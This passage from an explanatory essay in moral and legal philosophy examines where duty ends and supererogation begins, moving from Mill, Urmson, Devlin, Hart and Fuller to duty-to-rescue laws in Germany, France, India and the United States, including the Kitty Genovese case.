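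Latitude also seems to excuse too much. A neighbour who sees the fire might say that he helps people often enough and has chosen not to phone tonight. Some Kantians reply that a person who refuses to help when helping would be almost no burden has never really adopted the end. This is convincing, but according to the encyclopedia, it makes permission to refuse depend on how burdensome helping is, and latitude by itself has nothing to do with burden.

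### Mill on debts and merit

Mill calls an act wrong if the person who does it deserves punishment, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. On this view, duty is something that others may exact, like a debt. They may decide that compelling someone isn't worth the trouble, but a person they do compel has no ground for complaint. If an act is merely admirable, others may only persuade and encourage people to do it.

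Mill called a duty imperfect when nobody has a right to its performance. People have a duty to be charitable, but no particular poor person can claim charity from a particular giver on a particular day. A duty of justice always corresponds to someone's right, which for Mill meant a claim that society ought to protect. Unlike Kant, he thought other people could impose sanctions for a lack of charity, so someone who never gives may deserve reproach even though they have violated nobody's right.

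Mill still needed a way to tell which omissions deserve punishment, and so where duty ends. He offered one in 1865, in a book on the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who coined the word "altruism". Mill called Comte "a morality-intoxicated man". Comte wanted people to live for others and starve their personal desires, and he even condemned eating more than health and strength required.

Mill argued against Comte that the self-sacrifice of each cannot produce happiness for all if people really feel it as a sacrifice. He thought the inhabitants of a besieged town should accept rationing cheerfully, but that nobody would choose a siege as the ideal life. He also accused Comte of repeating the Calvinist mistake of believing that whatever is not a duty is a sin. Mill thought Catholic moralists had been wiser to set a higher standard for saints than for everyone else, and he adopted this distinction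 without the doctrine of salvation.

Mill held that everyone must respect the essential interests of others when pursuing their own aims, mostly by not harming or obstructing them. People must also keep their promises and give whatever help has become customary, because anyone who enjoys the advantages of society leads others to expect such help. Sacrifice beyond this standard earns gratitude and praise, provided it is voluntary.

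Mill expected the standard to rise, since people come to treat a virtue as an obligation once it is common. This resembles Aquinas's hope that laws could gradually require more of citizens, though Mill was writing mainly about blame. But customs can be bad. In a town where nobody shelters runaway slaves, there is by this standard no duty to shelter one, and a person who turns a fugitive away has only failed to do something meritorious.

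A utilitarian also has to explain why duty has limits. Early in *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness, which seems to make every second-best act at least slightly wrong. He can still limit duty if punishing or reproaching people for most such acts would do more harm than good. Mill's criticism of Comte suggests that it would. He thought that a society which demands only the minimum usually gets much more, because people whom it prevents from doing harm will put their energy into something useful. He offered no evidence for this claim about how people behave.

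### Does the harm principle forbid compulsory good deeds?

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may coerce an adult, by legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to others. Philosophers now call this the *harm principle*. Other people may argue or plead with him for his own good, but they may not make him suffer for refusing.

Mill thought his harm principle still allowed society to compel some acts that benefit others, such as giving evidence in court, taking a fair share in the common defence, and joining in other work that society needs. He thought society could also hold people responsible for failing to save a life or to protect the defenceless. He reasoned that people can cause evil by inaction as well as by action. But he wanted much more caution about inaction, so he made answering for harm one fails to prevent an exception to the rule that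 people answer for the harm they do.

Whether these examples fit the harm principle depends on which of Mill's statements of it we follow. He says that society may use its power to prevent harm, and a law that makes the neighbour phone does prevent harm. He soon adds that the conduct society wants to deter must be likely to produce evil to someone else, and the neighbour's silence did not start the fire. We can say that his silence harmed the family if we already think he ought to have phoned. But if every failure to help counts as harm, the principle hardly limits compulsion.

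Mill would compel good deeds only when they are "obviously a man's duty". The harm principle therefore does not settle which good deeds people owe, and needs a separate account of duty, such as the one he gave in his book on Comte. That account is less generous to strangers. Its basic rule requires people only to avoid harming others and to do the good they have undertaken to do, so a duty to rescue a stranger has to come from custom.

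Under Mill's principle, the state may require the neighbour to phone, but not to pay for the family's next holiday, because paying for it would prevent no harm. Mill also counted hostile opinion as a form of coercion, so the other neighbours may not hound this one for failing to be a hero.

Even when someone is answerable for failing to act, Mill allowed two reasons for not holding him to account. He may behave better when left to his own discretion, or enforcement may cause worse evils than it prevents, which Bentham called unprofitable punishment. Mill thought that in these cases the person should judge himself by his own conscience, and more strictly because nobody else will judge him.

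### A rich man who gives nothing

Suppose a rich man pays his debts and taxes and keeps his promises, but has never given money to anyone in need. On Bentham's view he ought to give whenever the money would do more good elsewhere, so he is in the wrong nearly all the time. Bentham would not have courts try him for meanness, which is as hard to define as ingratitude. But hungry people benefit from money whatever the giver's motive, and a law that set a fixed amount would be clear and fairly cheap to enforce. Bentham's arguments therefore count against prosecuting the man for his character, but hardly at all against taxing him more.

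For Kant, how we judge the man depends on his policy. If he has made it a principle never to help, he has a vice. If he always means to give but never does, each failure is only a lack of virtue, though after forty years it is hard to believe that he ever adopted helping others as an end. Stohr (2023), in *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty*, argues that the indifference of the world's rich to the poor results at least partly from vice, because self-love and self-conceit interfere with their moral commitments.

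Kant holds that nobody may force a rich man to be beneficent, but the political philosopher Chris Surprenant reads Kant as allowing taxes to meet people's basic survival needs. Loriaux, in *Kant and Global Distributive Justice*, cites Kant's claim that the unequal wealth that makes beneficence possible is mostly the result of unjust government. If the man owes his fortune to such injustice, his gift may be closer to repayment than to generosity.

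Mill would think a rich man who gives nothing to charity deserves some blame, since charity is a duty, though he violates no particular beggar's rights. How much blame depends partly on what other rich people in his society usually give. The state may make him pay his share of what society needs. If he does everything customary and still keeps a fortune, others may try to persuade him to part with it and dislike him for refusing, but they may not punish him.

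Suppose the man changes his mind and gives away a tenth of his income, far more than anyone he knows. In Kant's view, he earns merit from the first gift if he gives because he has made the happiness of others his end. In Mill's view, he earns merit only once his gifts exceed what people customarily expect. In Bentham's view, he still does wrong by keeping the rest as long as it would do more good elsewhere.

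## Morality as a minimum: Urmson, Devlin, Hart and Fuller, 1957 to 1964

Mill thought that people may exact a duty from someone as they exact a debt. In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), Urmson took up the comparison and argued that a society should exact only a minimum, leaving the rest to ideals that people adopt for themselves. By 1964 the English judge Patrick Devlin, the Oxford philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart and the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller had all described the law's demands as a minimum too, though Devlin and Hart disagreed about what it should include.

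### The grenade and the plague city

Urmson imagined a training exercise in which one soldier drops a live grenade and another throws himself on it and dies. He thought it plain that the second soldier would not have failed in his duty by staying where he was, that no one could have told him he ought to have jumped, and that no officer could decently have ordered him to.

Urmson thought that some heroic acts are duties. A terrified doctor who stays with his patients when plague strikes their city is a hero, but he is doing his job. A doctor from somewhere safe who volunteers to join him goes beyond duty, because nobody could have required him to come.

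The doctor who volunteers may well say that he only did his duty. Urmson accepted that he can feel bound to go and would reproach himself for staying at home. But nobody else could have reproached him, and he would not tell his colleagues that they had to come too. This is puzzling because someone who thinks he ought to do something must normally think that anyone in the same position ought to do it as well. In her 1982 reply to Urmson, also called *Saints and Heroes*, Pybus noted that on Kant's theory, an act the doctor holds himself categorically bound to do is one that reason requires of everyone. Urmson's best answer is probably that the doctor is wrong about what he owes, but that the mistake is to his credit.

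### Urmson's five reasons

Urmson gave five reasons for separating basic duties from higher ideals. These reasons mostly concern the code that a society teaches its members and enforces by blaming those who break it.

Urmson argued that some rules need exceptional pressure behind them because people could not live together tolerably if they broke them. A world without saints and heroes would be poorer, but life in it need not be brutish or short. The pressure a rule needs has to depend on what would happen if people generally broke it, not on what is at stake on one occasion. A broken promise to return a book does far less harm than a grenade that kills six men, but a society cannot function if nobody keeps promises, while an army can function if nobody falls on grenades. This is a good reason to concentrate blame on promise-breakers, but it assumes that blame loses force when people spread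 it over more kinds of conduct, which Urmson did not show.

Duties must also lie within the capacity of ordinary people, as Aquinas had said of laws. Urmson pointed to the United States' ban on the alcohol trade in the 1920s. People broke the law systematically, and as they got used to breaking it they lost respect for law in general. He feared that a moral code that made heroism a duty would lose respect in the same way, and that ordinary people would conclude that duty was not for people like them.

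Most Americans in this example were able to stop drinking but many didn't want to, so it is not quite about capacity. If unwillingness counts as incapacity, people can reduce their duties by being stubborn, and slave owners who could not face losing their income would have had no duty to free anyone. Urmson therefore needs a standard for what people could manage if they tried, which may be higher than he supposed. In *Against Supererogationism*, a thesis that denies that any good act lies beyond duty, van Niekerk (2006) points to South Africa's transition to democracy, whose leaders believed that morality required the oppressed in general to forgive their oppressors. He says that this forgiveness occurred. That is evidence of what large numbers of people can do, though it doesn't establish that a person who stayed bitter did wrong.

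Another reason is that the moral code must be simple. Ordinary people have to apply it without a supreme court to interpret it, so it can only contain rules about kinds of act that are easy to recognise and almost always good or almost always bad, such as keeping promises and killing. Someone who goes abroad to nurse lepers may do great good, but it would be ridiculous to expect everybody to go, and no manageable rule could specify who should. This argument counts against a duty to nurse lepers, but not against a duty to give away half of one's income, which is extremely demanding yet easier to state than the rules about when a promise lapses. Some accepted duties are not simple either. Pybus suspected that Urmson had confused the duties of a role, which a rulebook can list, with the vaguer obligations that people have simply as people. For example, a grown man can neglect his ageing mother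 even though nobody can codify what he owes her.

Urmson also thought that a duty is something others may demand even when they stand to benefit. I may demand that you keep your promise to me, and reproach you if you don't. If I run out of cigarettes and you don't offer me one, I can't tell you that you have failed in your duty, even if you later feel ashamed of your meanness. Strangers likewise can't reproach us for not looking after them when they are ill.

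This describes the line well but does little to explain why it falls where it does. The family in the burning house could surely reproach a neighbour who watched and never phoned for help, although they may be strangers to him and he never promised them anything. Saying that they may demand a phone call but not a month of nursing only restates what we wanted to explain. In the case of the grenade, the reason the survivors can't complain doesn't seem to be simply that any of them could have jumped. If one of the squad had already been wounded and could not move, he could say "You ought to have died for us" without hypocrisy, and it would still be a shocking thing to say.

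Urmson's fifth and last reason is that acting well freely is better than acting well under pressure, even when the pressure is only moral. People have to put up with pressure to do their basic duties, but elsewhere encouragement and praise are better than demands. He allowed that we might press someone a little to be kind as well as just, but thought it would be an outrage to press a man to sacrifice his life for others.

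A critic can grant all this and still say that the soldier who stays put does wrong. Mill separated what a person deserves from what anyone should impose on him, and there may be excellent reasons never to reproach a man for saving his own life. Urmson evidently thought the reproach would be undeserved as well as unkind. But the value of free choice does not by itself show that the reproach is undeserved, because a person can freely choose to do a duty. Van Niekerk adds that a society whose members feel some pressure to be generous and forgiving seems better than one whose members regard both as optional. Urmson partly concedes this in his remark about pressing people to be kind.

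Even Bentham could accept most of these reasons, since he could agree that a code demanding heroism would backfire. He could treat Urmson's minimum as a sensible policy for assigning blame and still hold that the soldier who stayed put might have done less than he ought. Urmson expected utilitarians to find room for saints and heroes more easily than followers of Kant would, and his own reasons are close to utilitarian ones. None of them rests directly on the fact that the soldier would lose his life. *Obligation, Supererogation and Self-sacrifice* (1987) later asked whether an act can cease to be required solely because it would demand too great a sacrifice from the person.

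### Can we admire saints and owe nothing?

Pybus denied that there is a higher morality of ideals above the morality of duty. She argued that if I sincerely call the soldier morally good, I am committed to thinking that people ought to be like him, and therefore that I ought to try to be like him too. In her view, someone who says that self-sacrifice is the supreme moral ideal but sees no reason why he or anyone else should pursue it is confused. He may enjoy the spectacle of heroism, but he isn't making a moral judgement.

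Pybus saw that this could lead to absurdity. If every soldier jumped on the grenade, most of them would die for nothing, and if every doctor moved to the plague city, the rest of the world would have no doctors. So she held that praising an act commits us to developing the virtue behind it, which takes different forms in different lives. An agoraphobic woman who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may need as much courage as the soldier did. People don't accept bias as an excuse for injustice, and Pybus saw no reason to accept timidity as an excuse for a lifetime of doing only the basics. She concluded that we all ought to be heroic, meaning as brave as is humanly possible.

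Urmson can agree that anyone who admires courage has an imperfect duty to become braver. But Pybus gives no argument for the further claim that they have a duty to be as brave as humanly possible. He can also point out that people admire more ideals than they could live up to at once. Someone may morally admire both the doctor who leaves for the plague city and the doctor who turns down the trip to look after a disabled son, but nobody can fully follow both examples.

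Pybus also says that we have a duty to spend as much courage as we need to fulfil the demands of morality. That is true, but it doesn't settle the question of whether morality demands that anyone jump on the grenade. Her view is less severe in practice than it sounds, since she would not go round telling people to be heroes and thinks we may sometimes excuse a loss of nerve. She and Urmson would treat the surviving soldiers in much the same way, but they disagree about whether a survivor who thinks he fell short is right. Patricia McGoldrick defended Urmson's position in 1984, and Pybus answered her in *A Plea for the Supererogatory* (1986).

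In a 1988 essay on the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, Urmson regretted the word "supererogation", but he still believed, contrary to Pybus, that saints and heroes do more than their duty. His own article had contributed to the word's broad use by counting kindness and generosity, along with heroism, as going beyond duty. Not all of his five reasons covered that whole range. Anyone can offer a cigarette, so the limits of ordinary capacity do not explain why sharing one is not a duty, and nagging a smoker to share is not outrageous. The point about who may make demands applies to offering a cigarette as well as to falling on a grenade, which may be why it seems to do little more than describe the line between duty and what lies beyond it.

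### Wolfenden and Devlin

While Urmson was writing about blame, Britain was debating whether private sexual conduct should be a crime. In September 1957 a government committee under Sir John Wolfenden reported on homosexual offences and prostitution. Sex between men was then a crime in Britain, and all but one of the committee's members recommended decriminalising it for consenting adults in private. The committee argued that the criminal law exists to preserve public order and decency and to protect people from offence, injury and exploitation. Unless society means to treat crime and sin as the same thing, it said, there has to be a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business". The committee applied the same test to prostitution, recommending that the law deal with soliciting in the street, as a public nuisance, but not with the sale of sex itself. Its reasoning was close to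 Mill's harm principle.

Devlin had at first agreed with the report, but by the time he lectured on it to the British Academy in 1959 he had changed his mind. He pointed out that English law already enforced morality for its own sake. A murderer cannot plead that his victim asked to die, so Devlin thought the law must be protecting a moral principle, the sanctity of life, as well as the victim. He also thought that a society depends on shared ideas, including ideas about how to live, and falls apart if its members cease to share them. He concluded that a society may suppress vice by the same right that it suppresses treason. He saw no theoretical limit that could tell lawmakers in advance which private vices to leave alone. One man who gets drunk at home every night threatens nobody, he said, but half the population doing so could threaten society.

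Devlin would identify the shared morality by asking what a jury of twelve ordinary people would agree on after discussion, rather than by counting votes. Majority dislike of a practice isn't enough without real reprobation. He thought no society could do without "intolerance, indignation, and disgust".

*Legal moralism* is the view that the immorality of conduct is in itself a reason to make it a crime. Philosophers usually cite Devlin as its leading modern defender, but the label fits him only roughly, since his main argument is that immorality endangers society, which is an argument about harm.

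Devlin also limited the power he had given lawmakers. They should tolerate as much freedom as the integrity of society allows, respect privacy as far as they can, and move slowly, because what people will tolerate changes from one generation to the next. Above all, he said, the law is concerned with the minimum and not with the maximum, and much of the Sermon on the Mount would be out of place in the Ten Commandments. Urmson had made the same comparison a year earlier, when he wrote that even devout admirers of the Sermon cannot treat a failure to turn the other cheek like a breach of the Commandments. Devlin thought poorly of anyone who behaved well only to escape punishment, and he wanted societies to set standards above those of the law, but he didn't want judges to apply them.

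Devlin's test gives a sensible answer for the house fire. Twelve ordinary people might well feel real reprobation for a man who watched from his window and phoned nobody, so Parliament could legislate against that, but they would feel none for a neighbour who phoned and stayed on the pavement.

### Hart's reply to Devlin

Hart answered Devlin on the radio in 1959 and at length in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He agreed that a society needs some shared morality, including rules against violence and deceit. But he saw no evidence that it needs all of its existing morality, or that people who depart from conventional sexual morality are hostile to the rest of it. Hart thought Devlin's claim had no better support than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes.

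Devlin might say that a society is its shared morality, so that changing the morality destroys the society. Hart thought this made the claim true by definition and therefore useless. If a country's views about sex change while its people go on living together, nobody would ordinarily say that one society had perished and another had replaced it. He compared such a change to a peaceful amendment of the constitution, not to treason. As for the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to murder, he thought the law could be protecting people from their own bad decisions, which is paternalism and does not require a belief in punishing sin.

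Devlin's appeal to disgust worried Hart more than anything else in the lecture. He said lawmakers should ask whether disgust rests on ignorance, superstition or misunderstanding before they act on it, since even a jury's unanimous revulsion shows only how the jurors feel.

Devlin later explained that departures from shared morality, like subversive acts, are capable of threatening society, though not all of them do. He concluded that neither can be beyond the law's reach in principle. This position is more modest, but nearly any conduct meets its standard if enough people take part. It also means that whether a particular departure does threaten society is a question for evidence. Parliament adopted the Wolfenden proposal for England and Wales in 1967, and English society did not disintegrate. Someone could object that it became a different society, but that objection relies on the definition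 of society Hart had rejected.

### Hart's minimum content of natural law

Both men argued from what a society needs to survive, and Hart had already worked out his own answer in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He accepted Urmson's division. He described duty as the bedrock of social morality but not the whole of it, with saints and heroes as the extreme cases of people who do more, in the eighth chapter, *Justice and Morality*. Melden's *Essays in Moral Philosophy* (1958), which first printed Urmson's article, also contained an essay by Hart on legal and moral obligation.

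In the ninth chapter, *Laws and Morals*, Hart considered whether there is any truth in the old idea of natural law. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that human beings have a proper end, which for Aquinas included the knowledge of God. Hart followed Hobbes and Hume and started from a much less controversial claim, that most people most of the time want to go on living. He claimed only that they do want this, not that they must, and that anyone asking how people should live together has to take it for granted. He then listed five obvious facts about people and their surroundings, and argued that, given those facts, any society needs certain rules if it is going to last. He called these rules the *minimum content of natural law*.

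The argument from *human vulnerability* is the simplest. People are sometimes inclined to attack one another, and their bodies are easy to injure, so they need rules against killing and wounding. Hart thought that without these there would be no point in having any other rules. But people could have been less vulnerable. Some animals have shells that make them virtually immune to attack by their own species, and if people grew such shells, one obvious reason for "Thou shalt not kill" would disappear.

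*Limited altruism* explains both why rules are needed and why they can work. Angels would never be tempted to harm anyone, so they would need no rules against it, while devils bent on destruction, whatever the harm to themselves, would obey none. Human beings are in between, since they care about others, but unreliably and within a limited range, and they are aggressive often enough to wreck a society that does nothing about it.

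The remaining facts do more specific work:

- *Approximate equality.* Nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, so people have reason to accept mutual restraint.
- *Limited resources.* Food has to be grown, and crops fail if anyone may trample or take them, so some form of property is necessary. Since people also divide up their work, they need to be able to rely on promises.
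- *Limited understanding and strength of will.* Most people can see that the rules benefit them, but everyone is sometimes tempted to take the benefits and break the rules.

Hart explains punishment by the last of these. The threat is meant to guarantee that those who would obey willingly will not lose out to those who would not. It is not meant to be the normal motive for obedience, since people obey for many reasons, including respect for the rules. A farmer would be foolish to leave his neighbour's crops alone while the neighbour stripped his fields, so he needs to know that someone will stop the neighbour. Hart thought that small, close-knit groups might manage without such a guarantee.

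Great sacrifices don't need the same guarantee. The soldier who jumps on the grenade saves his comrades whether or not anyone else would have jumped, and a nurse in a leper colony does good even if everyone else stays at home. This may be one reason societies can leave such conduct to volunteers. It is only a partial explanation, because some good works, like paying for a lifeboat, need many contributors who each want to know that the others will pay.

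*Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) suggests that Hart ultimately based the content of social rules on these truisms, which he regarded as a matter of "natural necessity". But Hart admitted that a society can last without protecting everyone, as slave-owning societies did, provided that enough people get enough protection to help coerce the rest. The minimum is therefore compatible with great injustice. His rules are also mostly prohibitions, though they leave room for the active help that survival plainly requires, since a society that fed no infants would die out in a generation. But a society can last for centuries without making anyone phone the fire brigade for a stranger. Hart's argument shows what law must include but sets no upper limit on what it may add. For that limit, he relied on his case against Devlin.

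### Fuller's scale

Fuller (1964), in *The Morality of Law*, named the two halves of Urmson's division. The *morality of duty* starts at the bottom, with the basic rules without which an ordered society is impossible. The *morality of aspiration* starts at the top, with the fullest use of human powers, and Fuller found it above all in the Greek philosophers. Borrowing a comparison from Adam Smith, he likened duty to the rules of grammar, which a writer either follows or breaks, and aspiration to critics' advice on writing beautifully.

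Fuller used gambling to show how the morality of duty differs from the morality of aspiration. A moralist of duty asks whether gambling does enough harm to forbid, and will probably worry about ruined families but leave penny card games alone. A moralist of aspiration asks whether gambling is a worthy way for a human being to spend time, and may look down even on the penny games. Fuller thought that lawmakers can draw directly only on the morality of duty. In his view, laws cannot compel people to achieve the excellence they are capable of, but can protect them from the more serious accidents and follies that would prevent it.

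Fuller then pictured morality as a scale, with the most obvious demands of social life at the bottom and the highest human aspirations at the top. A pointer somewhere on the scale marks where duty ends and excellence begins. He thought moral arguments are largely unacknowledged disputes over the pointer's position. Moralistic people keep trying to move it upward, insisting that everyone is bound to share their ideals instead of inviting others to share them. Fuller thought long exposure to this can leave a person with a lasting distaste for the idea of duty.

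The pointer can be set too high or too low. If duty extends too far up, compulsion stifles experiment and spontaneity. If aspiration extends too far down, people start to weigh their obligations against their private ideals. Fuller imagined a poet who throws his wife into the river because he expects, perhaps correctly, to write better without her. This is a slightly odd example of a pointer set too low, since the poet puts his art above an obvious duty. In *Can you really do more than what duty requires?*, Crisp (2022) describes a plainer danger, blaming a great deal of suffering throughout history on moral standards that people can easily exceed.

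It is also unclear what the scale measures. If it measures difficulty, a soldier ordered to hold his position under fire ranks near the top though he is doing his duty, and a woman who lends an umbrella ranks near the bottom though she is doing more than hers. If it measures how much good an act does, the neighbour's phone call may rank above many acts of charity. Urmson worried that four classes were as crude as three, and the same worry applies to a single scale.

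Fuller offered no formula for deciding where duty ends and aspiration begins, but he argued that people can identify duties without knowing what a perfect life would be. The rule against killing, for example, can be justified without that knowledge, because people who kill one another off will not realise any ideal. He also thought that people accept duties most easily when they get something in exchange. In the clearest cases, they have agreed to the exchange, what each side gives is of roughly equal value, and their positions could be reversed, so that I may owe you tomorrow what you owe me today.

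Anyone's house can catch fire. Following a rule that everyone must phone the fire brigade takes a minute and may one day save a person's own life, so nearly everybody has reason to accept it. A rule that everyone must run into the burning house would kill some rescuers, and a sensible person might reject it even knowing that his own house could burn. Reciprocity gives weaker support to duties toward people who can never return the favour. A neighbour still has to call the fire brigade for a bedridden man with no telephone, who will never call it for anyone.

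## Laws that require rescue, 1837 to 2026

Germany and France have *duty-to-rescue laws*, also called Bad Samaritan laws, which make it a crime to ignore a stranger in danger. England and most American states have none, so a neighbour there who sees a house burning commits no crime by failing to phone the fire brigade. Yet a rule requiring everyone to make that call seems like a good candidate for a law.

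### Bentham's puddle and Macaulay's beggar

Bentham wanted a law requiring rescue, and in a footnote to *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence* he gave three examples of when it should apply. A woman's head-dress catches fire, and a man with water at hand looks on and laughs. A drunk falls face down in a puddle, and a passer-by who could save him by turning the drunk's head a little lets him lie. A man walks with a lighted candle into a room strewn with gunpowder, and someone who knows about the powder gives no warning. Bentham thought nobody would object to punishment in any of them.

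Bentham's examples don't raise his usual doubts about enforcing kindness, because the drunk survives whatever the passer-by's motive. But he limited the duty to help that a person can give "without prejudicing himself", and most help requires some sacrifice.

Thomas Babington Macaulay, the English historian and politician, drafted a criminal code for British India. In it he considered cases where rescue would demand much of the rescuer, and he disagreed with Bentham about rescue. The Indian Law Commission submitted the draft on 14 October 1837, according to *Jeremy Bentham and the Communication of Legal Authority* (Ollikainen-Read, 2025), which treats Macaulay as the draft's author and Bentham as an influence on him.

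Under Macaulay's rule, a person who causes death by failing to act is guilty of killing only if the failure was already illegal for some other reason. Suppose A lets Z starve. A is a murderer if he is Z's gaoler, Z's parent or a nurse hired to feed Z, but not if Z is a beggar who has no claim on him except humanity. Or suppose A lets Z try to ford a swollen river without warning him. A is a murderer if Z hired him as a guide, or if the authorities posted him there to warn travellers, but not if he happened to be on the bank.

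Macaulay admitted that a rich man who lets a beggar die at his feet is probably worse than many of the people his code punished severely, but he could not see where a legal duty to help should stop. If the law made the rich man spend a copper coin to save the beggar, it would be hard to say why it should not make him spend a thousand rupees, or make a man barely above beggary share his rice. A patient might die unless someone paid for him to spend a year at the Cape. A surgeon in Calcutta might be the only person in India who could perform an operation needed in Meerut, hundreds of miles away, and Macaulay thought nobody would call him a murderer for refusing to go. He argued that it is much easier to distinguish legal from illegal omissions than large sums from small ones, since what counts as a large sum depends on a person's wealth. He concluded that criminal law should keep people from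 doing harm and leave it to public opinion and teachers of morality and religion to give them reasons to do good.

This argument is strong against convicting the rich man of murder but weaker against a separate, minor offence of failing to help, because a mistake about where the line falls would then lead to a fine rather than execution. Courts also routinely decide questions of degree, such as whether a driver took reasonable care. Most of Macaulay's troublesome examples involve money, long journeys or lasting need, which a law about emergencies could leave out. But he was right that people should be able to tell in advance what will make them criminals.

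India's 1860 penal code followed his rule. Section 32 provides that words referring to acts "extend also to illegal omissions" (lawx.in, *Section 32 of The Indian Penal Code, 1860*). India replaced the code in July 2024 but kept this provision.

### The no-duty rule and its exceptions

Judges in England and the United States reached much the same position case by case. Under the *no-duty rule*, a person who did not cause a stranger's danger need not help.

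American law students usually read Yania v. Bigan on the duty to rescue, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1959. Joseph Yania and John Bigan both ran strip mines. Yania came to Bigan's mine on business and stood near a trench that held eight to ten feet of water. According to his widow's complaint, Bigan taunted him until he jumped in, and then let him drown. The court dismissed her claim. It reasoned that Yania was an adult who could see the danger and chose to jump, so Bigan had not put him in peril. The judges said Bigan had a moral duty to try to save him but no legal one.

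The rule has a growing number of exceptions. *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act* (Kleinig, 1986) describes how the courts began with parents' duties to their children, extended them to contractual relationships, such as that of a master and his apprentice, and later included people who had informally undertaken to look after someone. People who create a danger also have to deal with it. In 1980 James Miller, a squatter in an English house, fell asleep holding a cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction in 1983 because he had started the fire, even if by accident, and then done nothing about it.

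A treaty of 1910, which Britain and the United States joined, requires a ship's captain to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, "even though an enemy", so far as he can without serious danger to his ship and the people aboard. Doctors on land had no such general duty. In 1901 the Supreme Court of Indiana found no liability when George Eddingfield, a family doctor, refused to visit a dying patient, although no other doctor was available. Eddingfield gave no reason for refusing and, unlike Macaulay's surgeon, did not have the excuse of distance.

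Except at sea, then, a common-law duty to rescue depends on a person's connection to the victim. Courts would treat Bigan and the Indiana doctor very differently if the duty depended on how easy it was to help.

### What German and French law require

Section 323c of the German criminal code requires people to help in accidents, common dangers and emergencies when help is necessary (*erforderlich*) and can reasonably be expected of them in the circumstances (*zuzumuten*). In particular, they must be able to help without considerable danger to themselves ("ohne erhebliche eigene Gefahr") and without neglecting other important duties.

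Article 223-6 of the French code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril when he could do so without risk to himself or others. He may help in person or by calling for help. The article also punishes anyone who could safely have stopped a serious crime or an assault by acting at once but did not. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, or seven years and €100,000 if the victim is under fifteen. The maximum prison term in Germany is one year.

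Both laws require the neighbour who sees the fire to phone for help, but not to run in. The German wording can require more of some people than of others, since one can expect a doctor to give better first aid than an accountant. It might therefore require a fit retired firefighter across the street to do more than phone, for example to help people climb out of a ground-floor window. But it would still excuse him from entering the flames, however good his chances of success, as long as the danger to him was considerable. Under German criminal law, then, the capable do not owe heroism, a question Aquinas left open.

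A case from Essen shows how the German law works. In October 2016 a man in his eighties collapsed beside the cash machines in a bank lobby. The bank's cameras recorded several customers walking round him or stepping over him to use the machines before one phoned for an ambulance. He died some days later. In 2017 a court fined three of the customers between €2,400 and €3,600. They said they had taken him for a homeless man asleep. Medical experts thought that earlier help would not have saved him, but this did not affect the verdict, because the offence is failing to help and the prosecution need not prove that the failure caused harm. The court could therefore punish the customers without treating them as killers, which answers Macaulay's worry about treating the rich man as a murderer.

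Opponents of rescue laws can point to the origins of the German and French ones. The Nazi government introduced the forerunner of section 323c in 1935, making people liable for failing to help when helping was their duty according to "gesundes Volksempfinden" (healthy popular feeling). West Germany removed that phrase in 1953. France's law dates from October 1941, when the Vichy government was under German pressure after attacks on German officers. The post-liberation government kept the law's rescue provision in 1945. This history is a reason not to let public feeling decide what people owe, an objection Hart also made to Devlin's jury. It is weak evidence against the duty itself, because the Netherlands made breach of a milder duty a crime in 1881 and democratic parliaments have kept the German and French laws for some eighty years.

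### The murder of Kitty Genovese

Early on 13 March 1964 Winston Moseley stabbed Catherine "Kitty" Genovese, a 28-year-old bar manager, outside her home in Queens, New York. Two weeks later The New York Times reported on its front page that 38 respectable citizens had watched for more than half an hour while Moseley attacked her three times, and that nobody phoned the police during the assault. The story became the standard example of urban indifference and led to a long line of psychological research on bystanders.

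Much of it was wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked the trial records and local research and found no evidence that 38 people had watched. There were two attacks, not three. The first was in the street, where a neighbour shouted from his window and Moseley ran off. The second was inside a stairwell entrance at the back of the building, where almost nobody could see it. Some residents said they had called the police. Another neighbour, Sophia Farrar, ran down to Genovese and held her as she was dying. In 2016 the Times acknowledged that its article had grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived.

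Two men did behave much as the article described. A building superintendent saw the first stabbing and did nothing. A neighbour of Genovese opened his door, saw the second attack, shut the door, and phoned friends for advice before anyone called the police. A rescue law would have applied to these two, though the neighbour could have pleaded fear. Every such law requires knowledge of the danger, so people who heard a scream in the night and took it for a quarrel would not have been covered.

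The mistaken version still influenced the legal debate. Lawyers and philosophers met in Chicago in 1965 to discuss the duties of bystanders, and in 1967 Vermont became the first American state to enact a general duty to help. Early newspaper reports also exaggerated the crowd's behavior in a later case, in which customers were said to have cheered during a rape in a bar in New Bedford, Massachusetts. Minnesota and Rhode Island enacted duties to help soon afterward, in the early 1980s.

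| Place | When the duty applies | What excuses the bystander | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Accident, common danger or emergency | Considerable danger; other important duties; help one could not reasonably expect | One year in prison |
| France | Person in peril | Risk to oneself or others | Five years and €75,000, more if the victim is under fifteen |
| Vermont | Grave physical harm | Danger to oneself; important duties to others; someone else already helping | $100 fine |
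| Rhode Island | Grave physical harm at the scene of an emergency | Danger to oneself or others | Six months in prison and a $500 fine |
| Minnesota | Grave physical harm at the scene of an emergency | Danger to oneself or others | Small fine |

Vermont's penalty is about the same as a parking fine. The state's highest court also read the duty narrowly in 1981, when it held that the statute did not require a bystander to break up a fight, because stepping in would have exposed him to danger.

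### Can a duty to rescue stay small?

Richard Epstein, an American law professor and libertarian, made the best-known modern case against a legal duty to rescue. In *A Theory of Strict Liability*, Epstein (1973) held that people should answer for the harm they cause, and a man on a bridge who refuses to throw a rope to a drowning stranger did not cause the drowning. Epstein also doubted that lawmakers could keep the duty small. If a charity asks you for $10 to save a starving child in a country at war, and the money means nothing to you, someone will die if you refuse, just as in the rope case. Epstein saw no principle that would let the law demand the rope but not the $10, and once it demanded both, he thought it would be very hard to say where interference with individual liberty should end. A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Singer had compared a drowning child with a distant famine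 to argue that we must help in both cases.

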